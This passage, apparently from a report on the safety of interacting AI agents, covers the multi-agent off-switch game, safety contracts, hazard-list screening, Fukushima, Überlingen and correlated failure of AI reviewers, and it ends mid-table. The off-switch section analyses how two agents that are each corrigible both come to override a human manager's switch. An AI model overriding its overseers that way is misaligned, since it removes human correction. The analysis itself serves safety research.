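An AI agent is called corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, show that corrigibility can also be lost in combination. They start from a game for one agent that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. The agent can act at once and override the human's switch, wait for the human to approve or forbid the action, or switch itself off. The action has a value u, which is the same for the agent and the human, and switching off is worth 0. The agent does not know u. The human does, but makes mistakes, and approves the action with probability

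e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1)

where a larger β means a more error-prone human. By waiting, the agent gains a chance that the human will stop a harmful action, but risks that the human will stop a useful one. It counts as corrigible if waiting is at least as good, by its own estimate, as either alternative. If its belief about u follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this is the case when

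|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

In words, the agent defers if it is uncertain enough compared with what it expects to gain or lose.

Now suppose there are two agents, each with its own action, and let f(u₁, u₂) be the value if both actions go ahead. The agents choose at the same time, without communicating, and each knows what the other believes. An agent is individually corrigible if it would wait when the other is switched off. Agrawal and colleagues judge the pair by its Nash equilibria, the combinations of choices in which neither agent can do better by changing only its own choice. The pair is corrigible if both waiting is an equilibrium and, in every equilibrium, each agent finds waiting at least as good as the alternatives.

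In their example, each agent controls an advertising campaign and one marketing manager oversees both. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40 to 60, so f = 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. With σ = 1 and β = 1, the threshold is 0.5, and both agents are individually corrigible. The table shows the expected payoffs, with agent 1's estimate first.

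| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 is off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 is off, agent 1 gets a higher payoff from waiting (0.49) than from launching (0.48). But if both are waiting, agent 1 can raise its payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. Agent 2 then does better by launching too (0.10) than by waiting (0.03). Once agent 2 launches, agent 1 still prefers launching (−0.10) to waiting (−0.18). Both agents therefore override the manager, and this is the only equilibrium in which neither chooses at random. An agent that waits lets the manager run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money.

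The formula explains the change. Once agent 2 launches, what matters to agent 1 is the difference its own campaign makes:

z = f(u₁, u₂) − u₂ = 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂

Agent 1 expects z to be 0.38, not much below the 0.48 it expected when alone. But the variance of z has fallen from 1 to 0.32, which lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.16. Agent 1 is now fairly sure that its campaign helps, and the manager's fallible judgment is worth less to it.

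The result does not depend on the narrow margins in the table, because the same calculation makes launching together an equilibrium whenever each agent expects its own campaign to earn more than 0.3 and the other's to lose the same amount. The 0.3 threshold is well inside the range in which each agent is individually corrigible, although at the lower values both waiting can also be an equilibrium.

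The result depends on several conditions. If the values of the two actions add up, so that f = u₁ + u₂, the other agent's contribution cancels out, and any number of individually corrigible agents remain corrigible together. If the manager always chose the most profitable option, waiting would never be worse than launching. But small departures from addition are enough to cause the failure. A fixed bonus of 0.15 for running both campaigns would take an agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign over the threshold of 0.5. Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure with several other ways of combining the values.

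Their agents are idealised, with fixed beliefs and exact calculations. Only experiments with groups of agents can show how closely deployed systems resemble them.

### Is the specification simply wrong?

Many engineers would say that these accidents are ordinary cases of bad specification. The Mars Polar Lander accident supports this view. One project team was responsible for both the legs and the software, knew what both were supposed to do, and could have required the software to discard early signals. Leveson would agree that the requirements were flawed, so the disagreement is partly about terminology.

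Even if the fault lies in the specification, component-focused analysis misses it, because it checks each part against that specification. If the requirements omit sensor noise, a program that ignores it will pass. Engineers have a separate check, validation, for whether they are building the right system, but Kroll and colleagues point out that this too depends on anticipating the conditions of use. People usually discover that a specification was defective after an accident, when they know what it should have contained.

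The objection also assumes that someone could have written a better specification. In the advertising case, the company could require each agent to defer regardless of what the other does. That rule is sensible, but whether an agent follows it depends on what it believes about the other agent, so testing one with the other switched off cannot show whether it will. In the case of the retailer and the shopping agent that collected forty vouchers, each product has its own specification, and there is none for the whole that could be defective.

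### Would a larger component help?

If the harm arises between two parts, the analyst could treat both as one component. Franco and Gershenson accept this in principle, writing that a collection of agents is "just a *bigger* agent" as long as one looks at the whole system at once. If every agent has limited memory, an analyst could even check every state of the whole system and determine whether it is safe.

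Checking agents together can be hard because the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents. An agent with 100 states is easy to check, but ten such agents have 100¹⁰, or a hundred billion billion, joint states. Franco and Gershenson construct a population in which each agent is a small table that a computer can check almost instantly. Checking the whole population is PSPACE-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in computing time in the worst case. A real system may be far easier to check, especially if its agents exchange only a few kinds of message.

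Treating interacting agents as one larger component works well for a company that runs a handful of agents and holds all their logs, such as the owner of the two advertising agents. It works poorly in an open market, where different companies own the agents, nobody can see both sides of an exchange, and the participants change daily.

### Contracts between components

Software engineers address this problem with assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each component guarantees certain behaviour, assuming that the others meet their guarantees. If the guarantees fit together, engineers can check each part against its contract and draw a valid conclusion about the whole.

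*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a small example. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1. The team earns most if agent 1 chooses 1 and agent 2 chooses 0. If each agent may do only what is safe regardless of the other's choice, both must choose 0. But if agent 2 promises always to choose 0, agent 1 can safely choose 1, and the team gets its best result.

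In larger systems, the promises may depend on one another in a circle, with agent 1 relying on agent 2 and agent 2 relying on agent 1. Adalat and colleagues therefore check all the promises together and accept them only if they jointly imply a safety rule for the entire system. They then give each agent a filter, called a shield, that blocks any action that would break the agent's promise. The guarantee holds with certainty if their finite model of the environment is accurate.

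Contracts restore compositional safety where these conditions hold, and they would work on Spera's example too. The contract for the agent that sends email could forbid it from passing on anything it received from the agent that reads customer records. But the method starts from a stated safety rule for the whole system, so people must identify a hazard before the method can protect against it. Spera makes a similar criticism of assume-guarantee methods, although the alternative also requires a list of forbidden outcomes.

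*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) explains that classical software contracts do not transfer directly to agents based on language models, because the agents' instructions are written in ordinary language and their behaviour varies by chance. Such an agent therefore meets its contract only most of the time. If each of ten agents meets its contract in 99 percent of runs, all ten do so together in 90 to 99 percent of runs, depending on how often their failures occur in the same runs. Testing the agents one at a time does not show where in that range the system falls.

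A contract binds only the parties that accept it. The retailer and the maker of the shopping agent could agree on a limit of three requests per purchase, but a third company's shopping agent could still send more.

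## Why combinations drop out of hazard lists

Analysts who accept that safe parts may form an unsafe whole can still leave combinations off their hazard lists, partly because there are too many to discuss one by one. Analysts also screen out scenarios whose estimated likelihood or severity is below a cut-off. They often estimate the likelihood of a combination by assuming that its parts are independent, which can make a dangerous combination look negligible.

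### The number of combinations

A list of n items contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. A team that has 50 items on its list, spends ten minutes on each entry and works 40 hours a week would need about eight hours to review the single items, five weeks to review the 1,225 pairs and 82 weeks to review the 19,600 triples.

| Size of combination | Number | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
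| Single items | 50 | 8 hours |
| Pairs | 1,225 | 5 weeks |
| Triples | 19,600 | 82 weeks |
| Sets of four | 230,300 | 18 years |

Five weeks of meetings may be acceptable for a reactor but is hard to justify for a retailer's chatbot. Even these numbers are low, because most items can fail in more than one way. If each item has four failure modes, every pair of items gives 16 pairs of failure modes, or 19,600 in all. Order can matter too, since staff can repair a backup generator that breaks down a week before a power cut but not one that breaks down during it. The work also never ends, because whenever a supplier updates one of the 50 items, the team has one row to revise but 49 pairs to reconsider.

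Risk modelers have the same problem. Jackson and colleagues point out that a risk model with five parameters has ten possible pairwise correlations, and one with ten parameters has 45. Most people who model AI risk currently avoid estimating these correlations by treating all parameters as independent, an assumption that Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it from detection, so two steps of an attack become easier together.

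A Bayesian network, which is a diagram of causes and effects, can represent such dependence. Each effect has a table that gives its probability under every combination of its causes. An effect with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table of 1,024 rows, which experts have to fill in from very little data. A standard network also cannot contain a feedback loop. Jackson and colleagues see these difficulties as a strong practical argument for small models, since the added parameters may be so uncertain that adding them defeats the purpose. That is a good reason to keep a calculation simple, but the simple version still assumes there is no dependence.

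### A screening example

Suppose two things can go wrong at the retailer whose agent grants refunds. In condition A, the order database is down for a day, so the agent cannot check claims. In condition B, so many claims arrive that staff cannot check them by hand. Either alone is a nuisance, because staff can check an ordinary day's claims and the agent can handle a rush while the database works. If both happen together, the agent pays thousands of false claims. Each condition has a 1 in 100 chance of happening in a given year, and the team drops any scenario with a chance below 1 in 1,000.

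If the conditions are independent, the team can multiply their probabilities:

P(A and B) = P(A) · P(B) = 1/100 · 1/100 = 1/10,000

This is a tenth of the cut-off, so the pair drops out. But customers who cannot see their orders tend to ask for their money back. Suppose that an outage sets off a rush half the time. Writing P(B | A) for the probability of B when A has happened,

P(A and B) = P(A) · P(B | A) = 1/100 · 1/2 = 1/200

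The true figure is 50 times the estimate and five times the cut-off. Checking the yearly figures for the separate conditions would not have revealed the mistake, because both are correct. Even a weak dependence is enough for the pair to reach the cut-off, since an outage only has to set off a rush one time in ten.

Teams drop some pairs before multiplying anything. If a team first removes every condition that does little harm by itself, it removes both the outage and the rush before it considers them as a pair.

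Applying a cut-off to each pair separately also ignores the number of pairs. If a team lists 50 conditions that really are independent, each with a yearly chance of 1 in 100, the chance of any given pair occurring in the same year is 1 in 10,000, so the team drops all 1,225 pairs. But the chance that at least two of the conditions occur in the same year is about 9 percent. Even if only 25 of the pairs were harmful, the yearly chance of a harmful one would be about 1 in 400, well above the cut-off.

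### Fukushima

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast had six reactors and 13 emergency diesel generators. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake cut the plant off from the grid. The three reactors that were running shut down and the generators started, as designed. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami roughly 14 metres high reached the site. The operator, TEPCO, had prepared for about 6 metres. Only one generator kept working. Two others escaped the flood, but the water disabled the switchboards that carried their power. The tsunami also wrecked the pumps that brought in seawater for cooling and disabled the batteries at two of the three reactors that had been running. Fuel melted in all three. The working generator, at reactor 6, was air-cooled and its switchboard stayed dry, so staff could use it to keep reactors 5 and 6 safe.

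Suppose each generator had a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. If failures were independent, the chance of 12 together would be 1 in 10²⁴, which is effectively zero. The real chance was about the same as the chance of the flood, as with the two pumps in the flooded room. The loss of the grid and the flood were not independent either, since one earthquake caused both. Engineers had models of common-cause failure long before 2011, but they mostly applied them to equipment within one reactor at a time. At Fukushima, the reactors also harmed one another. Hydrogen from reactor 3 flowed through shared ventilation pipes into the building of reactor 4 and exploded there, although reactor 4 held no fuel at the time. Explosions also damaged cables and hoses that workers had laid to save neighbouring reactors.

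In 2008, a study for TEPCO calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could reach the Fukushima site, and the company asked for more research instead of building defences. Fukushima is therefore stronger evidence that people discount unlikely events with many consequences than that they fail to think of them.

### How far AI risk lists and research cover interactions

People who draw up a list of AI hazards often start from existing lists. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) gathers such lists in a database, which by April 2025 held 1,612 risks from 65 documents. One of its 24 categories covers multi-agent risks, including conflict, collusion and cascading failures. It accounts for 3 percent of the risks (roughly 48) and appears in 5 percent of the documents (about three). Its share of the risks is close to the average of about 4 percent per category, but only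 one category, the welfare of AI systems, appears in fewer documents. A few specialists have described multi-agent risks in detail, but almost all the other documents leave them out.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (December 2025) announced the current version, which adds nine documents and has over 1,700 risks. The announcement gives no new shares, though at least one of the nine documents, a research agenda by Anwar and colleagues, discusses multi-agent failures. The category leaves out some interaction harms because the database files them elsewhere, for example under competition between developers. According to the project's overview, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the database links each risk to its source, cause and domain, so a combination of two risks from different domains has no obvious place in it.

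Laws and policies have a similar gap. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to rate the coverage of each risk category in about 1,000 governance documents, most of them proposals from the US government. Multi-agent risks were among the five least covered categories. The ratings are rough, and the model tended to overstate coverage.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined 3,555 papers from AI ethics and AI safety. Only 163 dealt substantially with the other field, whether to use its ideas or to attack them. A language model sorted the content of these 163 papers into 15 themes. The rarest theme, that individual safety does not establish collective safety, appeared in six papers. This indicates how seldom the two fields discuss collective safety with each other. It does not measure how often the theme appears in all 3,555 papers,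 because the model did not look for it in the rest. Collusion between agents, for example, is a familiar topic within AI safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not check the themes against independent human judgment, and their collection ends in July 2025.

Interactions now get considerable attention in technical research on AI agents. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of multi-agent systems, draws on 197 works. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) reviews 262 papers on validating AI agents and classes 47 of them, or 18 percent, as mainly about multi-agent systems. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compares 40 sets of standard safety tests. Nine of these mainly concern multi-agent risks, the largest number for any kind of risk.

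All nine of these tests run in a sandbox, a closed test environment, and give the agents only limited tools. Li and colleagues find none that tests how failures cascade between agents in real deployments, or how agents there come to coordinate over long periods. None of the 40 systematically measures how safety declines during long use. Researchers have begun to test groups of agents, but their tests still largely leave out encounters like the one between the retailer's agent and another company's shopping agent, which have different owners and no common test environment.

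Developers have done less, at least in public. When they release a new model, they often describe it and the tests they ran on it in a document called a system card. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026) found that these cards lack multi-agent evaluations, with two exceptions. These are some basic tests of what several agents can do together, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing vending-machine businesses. Anderson works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which promotes research on such risks and so has an interest in reporting a gap, but one more exception would refute the claim. The claim dates from 26 August 2026, and later cards may contain more of these evaluations.

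### Which combinations to keep

Most combinations are harmless, so a team might reasonably decide to leave them out. In the example of the bursting pressure tank, three pairs of failures together contributed less than 0.3 percent of the risk. Studying 1,225 pairs also takes five weeks that the team could spend on single failures. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that more detailed risk models are worth the effort when data are poor, since the detail can give a false sense of accuracy.

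This is a good argument against examining every combination, but the team still needs a rule for picking out the few that matter. Multiplying the two likelihoods is a poor rule because it treats the conditions as independent, ignoring the links that make a pair dangerous. A better rule would keep a pair if the joint harm would be serious and the two conditions are connected because one could cause the other, a single event or supplier could cause both, or both would use up the same safeguard.

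The team then needs a likelihood for each linked pair. Two conditions can never occur together more often than the rarer of them occurs at all:

P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B)

So the team can give the pair the likelihood of its rarer event until there is evidence for a lower one. In the retailer's case this is 1 in 100, and the pair stays on the list. Anyone who wants to remove it has to show that an outage sets off a rush less than one time in ten. The same rule would have kept grid loss combined with generator flooding on the list for Fukushima, because one earthquake could cause both. It would also have kept a large San Francisco power cut combined with an overload of Waymo's remote assistants, because the power cut could cause the overload.

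The work remains manageable if links are sparse. If each of the 50 items links to four others, the team has 100 pairs to discuss, which takes about 17 hours. Links connect all three items in at most 300 triples, which take up to another 50 hours. The total is less than two weeks, compared with 87 weeks for all pairs and triples.

The rule's main weakness is that the team has to know the links, and some of them run through other companies' products. The team can partly check its knowledge by discussing a random sample of the pairs it considers unconnected. Discussing fifty pairs takes about a day, and if one turns out to be dangerous, the team's map of links is incomplete.

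No sample of scenarios can show that a hazard list is complete. Jackson and colleagues find no objective criteria for a sufficient set of scenarios, and coverage is only partial even in cybersecurity, where analysts have well-established classifications of attacks. They suggest that many current methods may give only a lower bound on total risk. A team can use a lower bound to help compare two safeguards, but not to establish that a system is safe enough to release.

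## Emergent behaviour in systems of systems

An analyst who follows the links between hazards soon reaches systems owned by others. Engineers who connected air defences, telephone exchanges and computer networks faced the same problem long before AI agents existed. Their field, systems-of-systems engineering, is the closest earlier discipline to the study of interacting AI systems.

### Maier's characteristics

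A system of systems consists of systems that work together although each has its own owner, who runs and changes it. Maier (1998), in *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems*, proposed two tests for recognising one. Operational independence means the members could still do useful work if separated. Managerial independence means they actually do run for their own purposes while they belong to the larger system. A missile fails both tests because its motor and sensor have no use of their own. An air defence network passes if its radars, missile batteries and command centres can and do operate separately.

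Engineers usually add three more characteristics. *Looking back and forward* (Cavalcante, Batista and Oquendo, 2024) reports that the field now requires all five. It illustrates them with drones that belong to several city councils and join up to monitor a flood.

| Characteristic | Meaning | The councils' drones |
|---|---|---|
| Operational independence | Each member can do its own job | Each drone flies missions for its own council |
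| Managerial independence | Each owner runs and changes its own system | Each council manages its own drones |
| Evolutionary development | The whole changes as its members change | Councils buy new drones and retire old ones |
| Emergent behaviour | The whole does something no member can do alone | The drones form flocks, split up and rejoin |
| Geographic distribution | Members exchange only information | The drones have no physical connection |

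Maier rejected geographic distribution as a test for a system of systems. In his view, separately commanded weapons form a system of systems even if they are all on one ship, while a network under strong central command is an ordinary system even if it covers hundreds of square miles.

### Four types

| Type | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | A central manager runs the whole for a set purpose and can order changes | An air defence network under one command |
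| Acknowledged | There is a manager and a common purpose, but owners decide on changes to their own systems | A battle-management system that several military services share |
| Collaborative | Members cooperate voluntarily, and no central body can compel them | The Internet, whose standards body cannot enforce its standards |
| Virtual | There is no central manager and no agreed purpose | A national economy, or the World Wide Web |

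Maier described three of these types, and other engineers later added the acknowledged type. According to *Architecting Approaches for Systems of Systems*, in the online systems engineering handbook SEBoK, the owner of a directed system may have the authority and money to require changes to its member systems. In acknowledged and collaborative systems, each member's owner can refuse changes.

Maier argued that many problems arise because managers mistake one type of system for another. If they treat a collaborative system as directed, they count on cooperation that may not happen. The International Space Station had a related problem, because it needed one Russian component to stay in orbit and NASA had little influence over when, or whether, the Russian agency would deliver it. If managers treat a virtual system as collaborative, its behaviour may surprise them. The Web's founders planned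 it for exchanging scientific data, but people soon used it for commercial, political and illegal purposes.

### Two senses of "emergent"

Emergent behaviour is system behaviour that arises from the interaction of the system's parts and is not found in any part alone. *System-of-Systems Complexity* (2013) allows for emergent properties that are expected or unforeseen, and beneficial or detrimental.

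Some stronger definitions, such as the one in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), add that nobody can deduce or explain emergent behaviour from the behaviour of the individual components. Philosophers call emergence weak if it can surprise people but follows from the parts and their interactions, and strong if nobody could deduce it even with complete knowledge of both.

Deadlock between computers, an example from *System-of-Systems Complexity*, shows that emergent behaviour can be irreducible yet predictable. Suppose a billing program locks the customer file and then the order file, while a shipping program locks the order file and then the customer file. Each program works correctly alone, but if each locks its first file before the other has locked its second, both wait for ever. The deadlock is irreducible in the sense that it disappears when an engineer separates the programs,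 but anyone who has the instructions of both can predict it. The four lock requests can arrive in six orders, and four of these end in deadlock. If each program needs its files for only a few milliseconds, the two will seldom deadlock, and a short test may miss the problem.

The drones are a similar case. Cavalcante and colleagues write that an observer who knew how each drone behaves could not deduce that a flock would form, but later in the article they treat emergent behaviour as deducible, even if unexpected. Both statements can be true, depending on what the observer knows. Watching drones fly alone does not show how they react to neighbours, but an observer who knows the rule for those reactions can simulate fifty drones and see a flock form.

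Hazard analysis needs the weak sense of emergence, because no analysis could find a strongly emergent harmful behaviour in advance. People could only watch for it in operation. Safety teams can leave open whether strong emergence exists, since deadlock and flocking are both weakly emergent, but they need to know how each system behaves when it interacts with the others.

### The Black Hawk shootdown

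On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. All four aircraft were serving in Operation Provide Comfort, which protected Kurds in a zone closed to Iraqi aircraft. An Air Force radar plane, the AWACS, was responsible for tracking and controlling both the fighters and the helicopters. According to the US General Accounting Office's review *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), the operation's aircraft had flown more than 50,000 hours without a major accident.

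Fighters were supposed to sweep the zone before other aircraft entered. The helicopters had an official exception because they flew so often to Zakhu, a town just inside the zone, but the fighter pilots did not know about the exception. The daily flight schedule listed only "as required" for the helicopters' flying times.

That morning the helicopter crews told the AWACS controllers that they were leaving Zakhu for a town deeper in the zone. They then flew into mountains, and the symbol that marked them as helicopters vanished from the AWACS screens. The lead F-15 pilot detected slow, low-flying aircraft and reported them twice. The controllers first replied that they had no radar contact there. After the second report they confirmed a contact but did not mention that it might be friendly.

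The helicopter crews could not hear any of this because they were using the radio frequency for aircraft on their way to the zone, while the fighters were using the one for aircraft inside it. Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, point out that a common frequency would not have been enough. The F-15s had new jam-resistant radios, and the helicopters did not. The fighters' orders listed the types of aircraft for which pilots should switch their radios to the ordinary mode, but omitted Black Hawks. The operation's commander later testified that his staff had presented the helicopters' separate frequency to him as a safety measure because they lacked the new radios. Each arrangement had a reason, but together they prevented the crews from talking to one another.

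Electronic identification also failed. An F-15 can send a query that a friendly aircraft answers automatically with a code, but the fighters saw no answer from the helicopters. The head of the Air Force's investigation blamed this on the helicopters using the code for outside the zone. GAO disagreed, because the fighters' equipment should have displayed an answer whatever the code. A separate, encrypted query briefly produced a friendly answer, which then disappeared, and investigators never found out why.

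The lead pilot flew past and looked at the helicopters for three or four seconds. He mistook them for Hinds, a Russian type that Iraq used. The Black Hawks carried extra fuel tanks that resembled a Hind's weapons, and the training photographs of Army helicopters showed them from the ground and without these tanks. He asked the other pilot to confirm. The second pilot answered "tally two", meaning only that he saw two helicopters. The lead pilot took this as agreement, and both fired.

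Leveson and colleagues conclude that all the equipment worked as intended, except perhaps the identification system. Several people, however, did not act as intended. The pilots had orders to report any unidentified aircraft to an officer on the AWACS who could have stopped them, but they did not contact him. About a week earlier, other F-15 pilots had at first ignored an order from such an officer. An Air Force task force attributed the accident to failures of individual performance by the AWACS crew and the fighter pilots, and one official counted more than 130 mistakes. The interaction between the two services' arrangements therefore explains only part of the shootdown. It explains why the helicopter crews had no chance to correct the pilots, but not why the pilots hurried.

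The command structure also fits Maier's warning about mistaking one type of system of systems for another. On paper, one air commander directed the whole operation, but he had fuller control over the Air Force's planes than over the Army's helicopters, and the two services had developed their equipment separately. Six months before the accident, helicopter pilots had complained that fighters too often locked their radar onto them, and had asked for a way to talk to the fighters. They got suitable radios only after the accident.

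### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo plane collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet under the control of a centre in Zurich. Each also carried TCAS, an automatic collision-avoidance system that works independently of ground control. When two aircraft come too close, their TCAS units coordinate so that one crew is advised to climb and the other to descend.

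BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigation bureau, reconstructs the last 50 seconds.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS advises the Boeing's crew to descend and the Tupolev's crew to climb; the Tupolev is already starting down |
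| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS advises the Boeing's crew to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller does not notice |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS advises the Tupolev's crew to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The controller or TCAS alone would probably have prevented the collision. Both aircraft had descended about 1,100 feet when they collided, so if the Boeing had had no TCAS and stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed roughly that far below it. If the controller had said nothing, the Tupolev's crew would presumably have climbed while the Boeing descended. The danger came from two unconnected safety systems doing the same job. The controller could not see what TCAS was advising, and TCAS had no information about the controller's instructions.

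The BFU found no technical defect in either aircraft and no evidence of a TCAS malfunction. TCAS advice was meant to take priority, but the international regulations were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the wording of the Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority. The Tupolev's copilot twice questioned the descent, and the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down.

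Some components on the ground did fail. The controller was working alone at two workstations because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice that management had tolerated for years. He noticed the conflict too late, and then said the Boeing was to the right of the Tupolev when it was to the left. He did not know that maintenance had switched off his visual conflict alert. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes before the collision but could not get through by telephone because the main lines were off and the backup had a fault.

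An ordinary failure analysis might have listed the late instruction and the dead telephone as hazards. It would have been less likely to list the correct TCAS advice, although the Boeing would not have descended into the Tupolev's path without it. BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS even when a controller instructs otherwise, and that aircraft automatically transmit TCAS advice to the ground.

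### Hazard analysis for combined systems

The two accidents support a design rule that Maier collected: "The greatest dangers are also at the interfaces." An interface hazard analysis has a row for each link between two systems, rather than for each part. The team records what should pass across the link and considers what would happen if the message were missing, late, wrong or open to misunderstanding.

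A team that works only from a diagram of existing links will miss some of the most important rows. The five parties at Überlingen (two crews, two TCAS units and a controller) form ten pairs. A team going through all ten would have to ask why nothing connects TCAS and the controller. The same exercise in Iraq would have revealed the missing link between the helicopters and the fighters. The team also needs to consider together all the links that lead to the same recipient, because the Tupolev's crew received two clear messages that were dangerous only in combination.

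Simulation can examine many links at once. Shefa and Topcu describe a method that simulates how a fault spreads, including along paths outside the normal connections between components. It can find interactions that FMEA tends to miss, but it has no formal way to assess the size of each risk, so it does not rank them.

An invented model of Überlingen illustrates what a simulation of the combined system can find. Suppose the controller instructs one of two aircraft just before TCAS acts, and in half of all cases his instruction is the opposite of the TCAS advice. Let q be the probability that a crew with conflicting instructions follows the controller. Then both aircraft move in the same direction in a share

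P = q/2

of these encounters. If analysts assume that every crew follows the intended rule, q is 0 and the simulation finds no danger. If three crews in ten follow the controller, the aircraft move the same way in 15 percent of encounters. The simulation is useful only if its builders vary how people respond, and they might not think of it if they have read only the TCAS specification.

These methods make analysts examine interactions between systems, but there is little evidence of how many hazards they find in practice. Cavalcante and colleagues reviewed 57 papers from 11 years of a workshop on software for systems of systems and called emergent behaviour perhaps the least understood aspect of the field. A year later, Shefa and Topcu called identifying it a "critical challenge". One obstacle is that the member systems keep changing. *Verification and Validation Issues in Systems of Systems*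 (2013) notes that owners want assurance about the behaviour of the whole, while constant revisions make integration difficult. A correct analysis can therefore be out of date a month after the team completes it.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The idea of independent ownership applies to AI agents almost unchanged. The retailer's agent and the shopping agent that collected forty vouchers pass both of Maier's tests, since each is useful without the other and each company runs its own for its own purposes. Together they form a virtual system, the type in which Maier expected new behaviour to arise at any time. Maier also rejected geographic distribution as a test, which suits AI agents because those with different owners may run in the same data centre.

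Systems of systems that include AI also change constantly, and may change faster than military ones. An air force takes years to replace its radios, but an agent built on a rented language model can start behaving differently after the provider updates the model, even if the company using it has changed nothing.

Documented interfaces are often missing. Maier argues that interfaces are all the designer of a system of systems can really design, and that their standards must cover meaning as well as format. In a road traffic network, for example, senders and receivers must agree on how to identify "here" and "there". AI agents often exchange ordinary language. A protocol can fix the format of the message "I expected better", but the retailer's agent still has to decide whether it is a complaint or a request for another voucher. Trained pilots had the same problem with "tally two", even though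 their vocabulary was much smaller. An analyst can add a row for the link to the retailer's agent but cannot list everything that might pass across it.

The list of members is also usually less complete. The difference is one of degree, because *System-of-Systems Complexity* describes the scope of any system of systems as "not known". But the controller in Zurich had a record of every flight in his care, and even the schedule in Iraq mentioned the helicopters. The retailer has no list of the agents that will contact it tomorrow, and may not be able to tell them from people. It therefore cannot check every pair, but it can analyse kinds of visitor, such as an agent that never stops asking or a thousand copies of the same agent. The results may not transfer to other industries, since *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* argues that emergent behaviour depends on how the systems in a particular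 domain interact.

Members of older systems of systems also had more reason to cooperate. The fighters and helicopters were on the same side. Internet companies gain from following common standards, and the large providers can refuse traffic from those that don't. Maier nevertheless warned that the Internet's methods of control depend on good intentions and are vulnerable to members that misbehave. The shopping agent's owner profits from every extra voucher, so the retailer cannot rely on goodwill, but it can still block the agent, much as an Internet provider can refuse traffic.

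Developers can copy AI agents and run them together far more cheaply than an air force can stage an encounter between squadrons.

Agents with different owners may use the same underlying model. Such agents would count as independent under Maier's tests, which concern who owns and runs each system, even if they all misread a message in the same way. In Iraq, the two services' crews could not talk because their equipment was too different. Agents that share a model may understand one another easily, but they are poor checks on one another's mistakes.

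## Shared dependencies and correlated failure

The more often two AI agents make the same mistakes, the less well one can check the other. Engineers call this problem common-cause failure in pumps and generators. Rausand and Lundteigen point out in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that it can undo the redundancy that a second pump is installed to provide.

*Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) attributes a common-cause failure to a failure cause, which disables a part, and a coupling factor, which exposes several parts to that cause. When a flood stops both cooling pumps, the flood is the failure cause and their shared room is the coupling factor. Coupling factors are usually easier to list, because an analyst who cannot foresee every flood, fire or burst pipe can still see which pumps share a room. Guidance from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, therefore groups parts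 by similarities such as manufacturer, maintenance and environment.

### The beta factor

The simplest way to quantify the problem is Fleming's beta-factor model. It is still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronics, according to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026). The model splits each part's failure rate λ into independent failures and common-cause failures that disable the whole group:

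λ = λ_ind + λ_ccf

The beta factor is the common-cause share, β = λ_ccf/λ. If β is 0.1, one failure in ten disables the spares as well.

Suppose three AI reviewers check the refunds that the retailer's agent grants, and each misses one error in ten. If they miss errors independently, all three miss the same one with a probability of 1/10 · 1/10 · 1/10, or one in 1,000. Now suppose that half of each reviewer's misses have a shared cause, so β is 0.5. The shared cause makes all three miss 5 errors in 100. For the other 95, let q be the probability that a given reviewer misses one. Each reviewer still misses one in ten overall, so

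0.1 = 0.05 + 0.95·q, which gives q ≈ 0.053

The probability that all three miss an error is then

0.05 + 0.95·q³ ≈ 0.0501

or about one in 20, which is 50 times the figure for independent reviewers. The formula comes from Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, who apply the beta-factor model to AI systems that audit other AI systems.

| Beta factor | All three reviewers miss | All ten reviewers miss |
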